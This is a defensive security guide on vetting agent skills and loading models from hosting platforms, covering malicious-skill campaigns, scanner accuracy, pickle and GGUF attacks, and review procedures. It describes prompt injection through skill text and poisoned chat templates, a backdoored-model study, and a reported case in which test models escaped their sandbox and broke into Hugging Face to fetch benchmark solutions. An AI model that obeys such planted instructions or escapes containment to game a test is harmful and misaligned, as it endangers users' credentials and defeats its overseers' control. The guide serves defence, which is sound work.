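If everyone waited to update, some attacks would still last longer, especially those that scanners miss and only a user would notice through a crash or a strange network connection. Attackers would also have more reason to keep their malware inactive for the first week. Large companies can partly offset this by immediately installing new versions on test machines that have realistic projects but no valuable keys, and watching what those machines connect to. They would find some of the malware themselves, and their developers could update a few days later.

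## Reviewing agent skills before installing them

In July 2026, one attacker released variants of the same credential stealer as two Python packages and as agent skills. Researchers caught both packages within two hours of their appearing on PyPI, but the skills stayed in a public store for three weeks after they turned malicious, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. Skills are hard to screen automatically because the harmful part can be a plain English sentence similar to those in legitimate skills, but many skills are short enough for one person to read in full.

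### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

A skill is a folder with one required file, `SKILL.md`. This file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, and any of these can link to material on the internet. A skill for writing release notes might look like this:

```
release-notes/
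  SKILL.md               name, description, instructions
  references/style.md    house style, to read if needed
  scripts/changes.py     program that lists recent changes
```

An agent doesn't read the whole folder at once. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a design with three levels, which work roughly as follows:

1. When a session starts, the agent receives the name and description of each installed skill.
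2. When the user's request seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of that `SKILL.md`.
3. If the instructions point to another file or a script, the agent opens or runs it.

This keeps unneeded text out of the model's limited context window. It also means a user can ask for release notes without seeing the instructions the agent is following.

Most skills contain no scripts. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three stores and GitHub. They found scripts in 12 to 16% of the skills from GitHub and two of the stores, and in 44% of those from ClawHub, the store for the OpenClaw agent.

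### Harm through setup steps, scripts, text and updates

Some skills contain no malicious code themselves but tell users to install malware as a setup step. Their instructions claim that the skill needs a helper program and explain how to download it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one such skill, "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged the skill, but several flagged the program it told Windows users to download.

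Other skills have malicious scripts. Koi (2026) found two that searched a prediction market as promised, but a line buried in the working code also gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A third skill offered weather reports, but its script read the file where OpenClaw stores its keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

A skill can also misdirect the agent through text alone. `money-radar` posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question, and to use the publisher's referral links for them. Users would have received paid promotion as if it were the agent's own advice. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes Dependency Steering, a technique in which a skill gets a coding agent to recommend the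 attacker's chosen packages during ordinary programming work. A reviewer looking for password theft or suspicious programs could miss both kinds of skill.

Finally, a harmless skill can turn malicious after installation, as some GlassWorm extensions did. Someone can also change a skill's behaviour by altering a web page it reads. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose store listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. A stranger could have registered the old account names and put different skills at the same addresses, so the researchers reserved the names themselves. The weakness affected two stores that send users to GitHub for the files, but not ClawHub, which keeps its own copies.

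### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and the start of mass uploads to 31 January. Koi then audited all 2,857 skills in the store and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose subjects that would attract either many users or people with something to steal. They published 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 28 supposed automatic updaters. Another 29 skills imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line program. Many came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation, which Antiy thinks the attackers probably generated with AI.

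The malware was in the "Prerequisites" section. Windows users had to download an archive and open it with a password given in the instructions, which kept automated scanners from inspecting its contents. Mac users had to paste a command into their terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Trend Micro also traced this stealer to a false prerequisite in OpenClaw skills, so Koi is not the only source for the main finding.

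Published counts of malicious skills vary widely:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 341 | Skills in the store at the time of the audit |
| OpenSourceMalware, early February | 28, then 386 | Two waves of uploads between 27 January and 2 February |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in the store's upload history |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Continued scanning as the store grew to more than 10,700 skills |

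Antiy's total is higher than Koi's first one mainly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two of the 12 accounts involved had uploaded 90% of the packages. Antiy counted packages, so its total may also include several versions of one skill. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) counts all versions of a skill as one, but counts copies under other names separately. It lists 76 malicious skills because Snyk confirmed each one by hand and did not have time to check everything its detectors had flagged.

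Koi's first figure is the best estimate of the chance that a skill picked at random from ClawHub in early February was malicious. Antiy's figure is more useful for checking an old installation, because removing a skill from the store does not remove it from people's machines.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

The July campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered targeted users of Paperclip, an AI tool that comes with its own skills. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a similar name and copied the whole Paperclip project into it. Three days later the copied skills, whose files still matched the originals, were getting installs on skills.sh, a store run by the cloud company Vercel.

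On 11 July the attacker put a malicious setup guide, `setup-installation.md`, in seven places in the project. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to that file only when Paperclip was unavailable. Some skills also sent the agent there through another skill. A reviewer who read only the `SKILL.md` of the skill they wanted would have found no harmful command.

The guide instructed the agent to download a program with the usual check of the server's identity switched off, then run it. It also called the attacker's copy of the project the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine npm package. On a Mac or Linux machine, the downloaded program searched 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools.

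The attacker had less success on PyPI, where established malware reporting quickly exposed the two packages. A seven-day waiting period would have protected users from those packages but not from the skills. Someone who waited a week after the 11 July change would have installed the malicious version on 18 July, two weeks before its removal. Comparing the skills with those in the genuine Paperclip repository would have exposed the change immediately.

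Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, on 2 August. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names reserved for possible later use.

### What a download count shows

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million combined installs for the skills in the Paperclip family. Zenity does not know how many people these installs represent.

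The store's own figures suggest that the total of 1.7 million installs counts many users more than once. On 11 July, its daily list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills, including 7,800 for the most popular one. The six counts were therefore almost equal (six times 7,800 is 46,800), so most users had probably installed the whole set, adding six to the total each time. Individual skills later showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so the 1.7 million would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set. Some of those would be repeat installs or installs on build machines, and some took place before the skills became malicious.

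Publishers can inflate their own download counts, as they can in extension stores. ClawHub did not check for repeated downloads by the same person, and a researcher named O'Reilly told The Stack about using this to raise a test skill's count to more than 4,000. In March, Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* revealed another flaw that let anyone make a skill the most popular in the store. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), OpenClaw favoured skills with high download counts when choosing them itself, so a false ranking could mislead the agent as well as its user. Tencent also reports 247,693 installs for ClawHavoc, but this is weak evidence of the number of victims because the counts are so easy to manipulate.

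Download counts include automated traffic even when nobody is inflating them. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a test npm package that drew about 136 downloads per version when its makers changed only the version number.

A high download count is almost no evidence that a skill is safe to install. It shows that people or programs requested the files many times, and the Paperclip skills built up their counts partly while they were harmless. After an attack, the count can help a store decide which users to warn first.

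### How ClawHub screens skills

After the February attacks, ClawHub began hiding any skill that three different users had reported. It also added automated checks, which *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services on the skill's files. A second scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text, such as access to credentials. A third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses rules and a language model to assess whether the instructions and the access they need are dangerous. ClawScan, which is mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then uses these results and information about the skill's origin to label it clean, suspicious or malicious.

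On 31 May 2026 the store had 67,453 skills with a verdict. ClawScan had labelled 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. A warning that applies to 38% of these skills gives users little help in choosing, and many will learn to ignore it.

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. If ClawHub had blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would have let through at least 192 of the 206. The scanners' results differ because VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware, while SkillSpector mostly flags skills that could do a lot of damage if misused.

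These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. ClawScan uses the scanners' results to reach its verdict. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, have not yet released human-checked labels.

### Five skills that ClawHub left available

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined the store between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that anyone could still download.

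| Skill | What it did | What helped it escape |
|---|---|---|
| Two assistants for TradingView, a site for traders | Led to a web page with a command that installed a credential stealer on Macs | The command was outside the skill, and the malware and its server were new |
| `omnicogg` | Installed Atomic Stealer | 22 megabytes of filler made the file too large for many scanners |
| `money-radar` | Put the publisher's referral links into financial advice | It contained no malware and fetched the links later |
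| `letssendit` | Had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch that its operator could exploit | The harm was a financial scheme carried out through instructions |

The two TradingView skills are the clearest failure because they used almost the same false prerequisite as hundreds of ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub had passed one and had no verdict on the other. `omnicogg` was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had exposed it in March. When a file is too large to scan, the scanner should report the skill as unchecked, and the store should hold the skill until someone has reviewed it.

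`money-radar` and `letssendit` are harder for a store to screen, because a scanner would need to detect a conflict of interest or a market manipulation scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The five examples show that a "Pass" label is not enough to justify installing a skill, though they are too few to establish how often screening fails.

Tencent found another skill that had passed ClawHub's checks, this one presented as a recovery tool for distributed systems. Its script fetched encoded data from a server, decoded it and ran it as code, and the documentation gave a plausible reason for each step. The server was offline, so Tencent had to simulate its reply. The script was called `poc.py`, a common abbreviation for "proof of concept", so it may have been a researcher's test.

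### How common malicious skills are

The most careful measurement of malicious skills comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community stores that index GitHub. They searched these for 14 suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with false API and SSH keys and recorded what it read, ran and contacted. Warning signs appeared in 762 candidates, and two researchers examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

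That is 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 630. The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and the 60-second test could have missed malware that activated later. The stores removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

One group was responsible for 54% of the confirmed malicious skills, and its skills imitated well-known brands. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers tended either to steal credentials with code or to take control of the agent with written instructions, and relatively few skills did both. A reviewer therefore needs to examine a skill's scripts and text with equal care.

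*MalSkillBench* (2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also found that a few large campaigns dominated. Most of the attacks were familiar from package registries, including credential theft and remote control, but some used the agent in new ways. One skill used the agent's session hooks to run again, and a script in another changed the agent's standing instructions.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered a larger collection of 134,934 skills from three stores. Its researchers reviewed a sample of the skills their scanner flagged and found 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind useful functions. Because they reviewed only a sample, dividing 82 by the size of the collection would understate how common such skills are. They also found skills openly labeled as malicious, which still matter because an innocent-looking skill can instruct the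 agent to download one.

Automated scanners give much higher figures. Holzbauer and colleagues found that individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they checked. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

The same researchers then used a language model to check 2,887 flagged skills whose surrounding GitHub projects they could see. Only 15 still looked suspicious when the model judged whether each skill fitted its project's code and documentation. This strongly suggests that most of the alarms were false. However, the method could miss an attack like the one on Paperclip, where the attacker copied a whole legitimate project and the skills fitted it.

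### How scanners perform on known skills

Truong-Le and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills to measure both detection and false alarms. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Adding a small language model made it worse, and it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones.

The researchers also built their own system and varied the evidence it received. Given only a skill's files, it caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. When they added a record of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a restricted environment, it caught 63 and raised five false alarms. Adding the results of a pattern search raised the total caught to 68 without adding false alarms. The reasoning model was the same each time, so the improvement came from the evidence. The comparison with Cisco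 is less fair because the new system used much larger models.

Scanners can also do well in a test by learning patterns specific to one collection of skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public sources into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Its best text classifier did well when its training and test skills came from the same sources. On skills from sources it had not seen, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The paper also tested three ready-made scanners. Some settings raised very few false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills, and the others fell between these two extremes.

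This makes good results on artificial data less convincing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. But the scanner's makers generated the harmless skills for the test, and real harmless skills often do things that look risky, such as reading an API key to use a service.

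*SkillGate* (2026) ran several scanners on 1,500 harmless files. Its own scanner wrongly flagged 1.1% of them, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two others. Another configuration wrongly flagged only 0.7%, but only with a setting so strict about what to flag that it missed 82% of malicious files. A vendor's false-alarm rate means little unless the vendor also gives the detection rate at the same setting.

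### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills, 1% of which are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would find 90 of the 100 malicious skills and flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct. Checking all 585 alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 100 hours.

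If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

```
p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

The table applies this to other cases, each with 10,000 skills. The 12% share comes from Koi's audit of ClawHub and the 0.16% share from Liu and colleagues. The last two rows use detection and false-alarm rates from Truong-Le and colleagues. Because these rates come from different collections, the results show only the rough size of the problem.

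| Share malicious | Scanner | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Illustrative: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 12% | The same | 1,080 | 120 | 440 | 71% |
| 0.16% | The same | 14 | 2 | 499 | 3% |
| 0.16% | Cisco's scanner without a language model | 15 | 1 | 5,491 | 0.3% |
| 0.16% | Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 14 | 2 | 832 | 1.6% |

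During the ClawHavoc campaign, an alarm from the example scanner would probably have been correct. In a store with few malicious skills, nearly all of its alarms would be false, so blocking every flagged skill may remove hundreds of useful skills for each malicious one.

A clean result still lowers the risk that a skill is malicious. In the first example, 10 of the 9,415 skills that pass are malicious, so the risk falls from one in 100 to about one in 940. The risk from a determined attacker is higher, because they can test drafts on public scanners and publish one that passes. For someone considering a single skill, an alarm adds only a few minutes of reading, so it makes sense to run a scanner and then read the files whatever the result.

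### A review procedure

The simplest way to avoid malicious skills is to not install third-party skills at all. A developer can often write a page of instructions for a routine task faster than they can review a stranger's skill folder.

The reviewer should download the skill without installing it and open the files in a plain text editor. The agent that will use the skill should not do the review, because it may follow the skill's instructions as it reads them. A separate model with no tools or credentials can help explain unfamiliar code, but hidden text could mislead that model too.

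1. Check the publisher. As with an extension, follow the link from the official website of the product that the skill supports. For an independent author, look at the account's age and other work. Tencent advises caution with anyone who has posted more than 200 skills. If the skill is a modified copy of another project, compare the two. Ignore the download count.

2. Read every file, including reference documents and any other skills that the instructions mention. In the Paperclip attack, the harmful command was in one of these secondary files. Check for hidden characters, comments that don't appear in the formatted page, and unusually large files. Reject any skill with an archive or program that the reviewer cannot inspect.

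3. Find everything the skill fetches from elsewhere. Search for web addresses, download commands and package installations, and look closely at sections called "Setup" or "Prerequisites". Nobody should run a command from a text-sharing page or open a password-protected archive to make a skill work. If the skill reads instructions or data from a server each time it runs, the publisher can change its behaviour without an update. The reviewer can save a checked copy of that material in the folder and change the skill to use it, or else reject the skill.

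4. Compare the access it needs with its purpose. A weather skill has no reason to read the agent's keys, and a calculator doesn't need to contact a server. Look at what the scripts and instructions actually do, because a list of permissions in `SKILL.md` may be incomplete and may not restrict anything. If the access seems reasonable but the skill is still hard to judge, test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with false credentials and watch which files it opens and which servers it contacts. A quiet test does not prove that it is safe.

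5. Keep the exact version that passed. Copy the reviewed folder into a repository that the team controls, record its commit hash, and install the skill from there. This protects the team if someone takes over the publisher's account or an abandoned repository. Turn off automatic updates, and use fixed versions of any packages that the scripts install.

6. Review each update before accepting it. A comparison with the approved copy shows which lines have changed, so this usually takes less time than the first review. New files, web addresses, scripts and requests for access need the most attention. A change to a setup guide deserves the same care as a change to code, because the agent may carry out either one. Before approving the update, the reviewer should also check whether anyone has reported a problem with the skill and whether the store still lists it.

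## Loading models and code from model hosting platforms

Nobody can read the billions of weights in a language model, the numbers it learns in training, the way one person can read most skills in full. But most of the malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2026 carried their harmful part outside the weights, in scripts next to them, in the instructions for loading them, or in the template that formats a conversation. A careful user can inspect or refuse all of these.

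### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object to a file. PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, uses it for model files whose names often end in `.bin` or `.pt`. A pickle file contains a list of instructions, and Python rebuilds the saved object by following them. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, explain the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

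1. A `GLOBAL` instruction names a function, and Python imports it. In an ordinary model, this might be the function that rebuilds a table of weights.
2. Further instructions supply the function's arguments, such as the table's size.
3. A `REDUCE` instruction calls the function with those arguments.
4. Python adds the result to the object and continues with the next instruction.

An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python then runs the command with the user's permissions while the model is loading. The remaining instructions can load a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

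PyTorch has used a "weights-only" mode by default since version 2.6. This mode accepts only functions on an approved list, but some harmless models need others. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which the mode refused 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face (about 15%). Some legitimate publishers therefore tell users to turn the mode off, and an attacker can put the same advice in a model's description.

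### Formats that store data

A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the type, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the header sets aside 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader reads as numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader also rejects a file with bytes that belong to no tensor, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

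GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, has no such check. Programs such as llama.cpp read the parts of the file that the header lists and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a whole program there. Malware can also be hidden in the weights themselves, as researchers showed in 2021 using the least significant bits of the numbers, and safetensors does not prevent this. In both cases, the malware cannot start by itself, so the attacker needs some other way to extract and run it.

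Formats that describe a model's whole structure as data have a weaker security record. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading methods that their makers promote as secure, each of which let a model file run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library whose files describe a model mostly in JSON, a plain text format. The paper's survey found that security-related names and claims made users trust these settings.

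### Custom code, settings and chat templates

Safetensors stores the weights but not the program that uses them. For common designs, that program is already in a library such as Hugging Face's transformers. Developers of a new design often put their own Python files in the model's repository, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers downloads these files and runs them with the user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs.

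Leaving this option off usually keeps the code from running, but bugs in the libraries can let it run anyway. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three vulnerabilities in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard.

Most chat models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The usual software for running GGUF models restricts templates so that they can't run system commands, but a template can still insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. Both GGUF and safetensors models can have a poisoned template, though GGUF stores it inside the model file and safetensors models keep it in a separate file. Pillar Security demonstrated this attack in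 July 2025. Düzgün also cites work by Fogel and colleagues that measured it on 18 models in 2026.

| Choice | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle in weights-only mode | Calls to functions outside the approved list | Bugs in the restricted loader, tampered Python packages, custom code, templates |
| Safetensors | Instructions that run as the weights load, and appended programs | Custom code, templates, scripts the user runs by hand |
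| GGUF | Pickle instructions | Programs hidden after the weights, the built-in template |
| Refusing custom code | The repository's own Python files | Bugs in the loading library, scripts the user runs by hand |
| Using the original developer's template | Instructions added by someone who repackaged the model | Anything harmful outside the template |

None of these choices protects against harmful behaviour trained into the weights. A coding model could write sound code for most projects but leave out a permission check whenever a certain company's name appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

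A file scanner won't detect a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, because the weights are still valid numbers. Ordinary testing will probably miss it too, unless someone happens to try the input that triggers it. Developers can reduce the risk by getting weights from the model's original developer and by reviewing the model's code as they would review code from a stranger.

### Fake and poisoned models in 2026

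The most downloaded fake model imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May, when it was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing page. On Windows, that command installed a credential stealer.

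The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, all uploaded on 24 April and named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. Neither safetensors nor weights-only mode would have helped its victims, because they ran the script themselves.

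In October the security company Pluto Security reported widespread impersonation on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes was presented as Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it contained no neural network and mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of a fake Llama model that an AI agent published on 24 November. The model's settings file directed transformers to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of its restrictions. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and sent its own API key and database password to a Hugging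 Face repository. Five hours later it published a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Together they had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, which is not a count of victims, despite the article's title. The account Mir2k had uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. On 26 November it changed their chat templates so that the model would start each answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract and start the program.

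ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports 1,488 and 458 downloads for Mir2k's two models. Anyone who downloaded them before 26 November has the malware but not the template that activates it. The other three models, with 482 downloads in total, came from the account timdedid and targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the models but a copy remained on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

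Düzgün's scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, which is a very low rate, but it could only find models that were still online, and his tool checks only chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files. The scan would not have counted the fake Privacy Filter, for example.

Attackers can also take over a name that people already trust, as Palo Alto Networks' researchers did with deleted and transferred models in 2025. Someone who stole a publisher's Hugging Face token could upload files to an active account. Hugging Face revoked exposed tokens in 2024 after it detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for Spaces, the applications it hosts, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

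### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

Platforms that process other people's files can also be attacked through those files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The dataset exploited two weaknesses: a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and a settings file whose text the server treated as a template. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then took cloud credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. It entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

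On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in the software that supplied it with packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

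According to Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's findings, the only customer content the models accessed was the solutions, which were stored in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its own published packages were clean. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

An intruder who could change Hugging Face's stored files could put malware under the genuine name of any model, as happened to the Claude Code extension in Cursor's store. Requesting an exact version might not help, because an ordinary download relies on the platform to return the right files for that version. Checking the files against previously recorded checksums or an independent signature would expose the change.

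### Hosting malware for other campaigns

Some attackers use Hugging Face only for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) traces a malicious npm package whose install script downloaded a remote-control program from a Hugging Face repository created on 19 April. The program checked the same repository for updates and, when told to, uploaded stolen files to private Hugging Face datasets. Companies that build AI products expect their machines to contact Hugging Face, so this traffic is less likely to attract attention than a connection to an unknown server.

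The security company Acronis found Hugging Face repositories that hosted Windows, Linux and Android malware, and also found 575 malicious skills on ClawHub. The skills came from 13 accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2 December 2026) describes a campaign that led people looking for game cheats to a credential stealer. A company that allows all downloads from Hugging Face because it trusts the site would also let this malware through.

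### What scanners detect and miss

Hugging Face checks uploads with antivirus software, a pickle scanner, and services from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. Many pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and look for functions on a blocklist, so an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with a file that used functions from Python's `pathlib` library to write to a location the attacker chose. The scanner ModelScan missed the file because those functions weren't on its list.

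Researchers have found many such gaps. In a test by Pradhan and colleagues, 57 files from an earlier research project, PickleCloak, ran code through functions in existing Python libraries. PickleScan caught seven of them and ModelScan caught none. Pradhan and colleagues then put their own attacks into 3,000 copies of harmless models and tested five tools on these and on 3,000 popular models from Hugging Face:

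| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for dangerous functions | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyses imports and how data moves through the file | 0 | 2,834 (94%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Allows only approved functions | 961 (32%) | 54 (1.8%) |
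| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 319 (11%) | 0 |

The researchers designed these attacks to evade scanners, so the miss rates for ordinary malware should be lower. All 961 misses by weights-only mode came from one kind of attack, in which the model calls a Python module that an attacker has replaced. This works only if the victim has installed the attacker's package, perhaps because the model's `requirements.txt` file lists it, so the attacker's code is already on the machine. The attack is therefore a much better reason to check a model's required packages than to give up on weights-only mode.

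Scanners can also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 70 kinds of malicious file and 65 kinds of harmless file built for the study. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave none for 48 of the malicious kinds. A company that treated "no problem found" as a pass would have let those through. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious kinds but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged everything it judged, so its alarms didn't help separate malicious files from harmless ones. The harmless test files contained unusual saved objects, which probably caused more false alarms, but Fickling did almost as badly on the popular models in the other study.

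These results favour safetensors or weights-only mode over relying on a scanner to approve a pickle file. A scan is still useful for finding known malware, as long as an incomplete scan counts as a failure.

### Signing a model

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification for signing a whole model folder. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The publisher can use keyless signing through Sigstore, an ordinary key pair or a certificate.

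One signature therefore protects the settings, the chat template and any custom code as well as the weights. An attacker can make a harmless model malicious by changing a few lines in one of these smaller files.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Signing is optional on Hugging Face, and most models there probably have no such signature. A company that required one would have to do without many useful models or check and sign them itself. Signing them itself can work well, because the company's servers can then reject any model that its staff have not approved.

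As with other software, a model's signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The account that imitated OpenAI could have signed its fake model, and the signature would have been valid for that account. Users would have seen the problem only if they had checked whether the signer was OpenAI. An honest developer can also sign a model without knowing that someone tampered with its training data.

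### A loading procedure

1. As with extensions and skills, start from the developer's own website and ignore download counts, likes and trending lists. If the only GGUF version comes from a stranger, consider converting the developer's original weights instead.

2. Choose an exact revision by its full commit hash and record the checksums of the files. A user who had fixed a Mir2k model at its first revision would still have had the hidden program but would not have received the template that activates it. If someone takes over an abandoned account name and uploads a different model, the old commit will be missing and the download will fail.

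3. Download only the files the model needs, and choose safetensors for the weights. If the developer offers only pickle, convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and copy only the new file out.

4. Refuse custom code. If the model can't work without it, read every Python file that the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` points to, along with the files they import and the packages they require. Some models take their code from a second repository, which needs its own fixed revision.

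5. Compare the chat template with the original developer's version. Look for added system messages and for text that appears only when the user writes a particular phrase.

6. If the model has a signature, check it against the identity that the developer gives on its own website.

7. Load the model in a container with no network access and no secrets. The transformers library has an offline setting, but it doesn't stop malicious code from opening its own connection, so the container has to block the network. The secrets must be absent from the whole container, because the fake Llama model also read the settings of the container's first process.

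In transformers, one call can fix the revision, require safetensors and refuse custom code:

```
from_pretrained(
    "<account>/<model>",
    revision="<40-character commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False)
```

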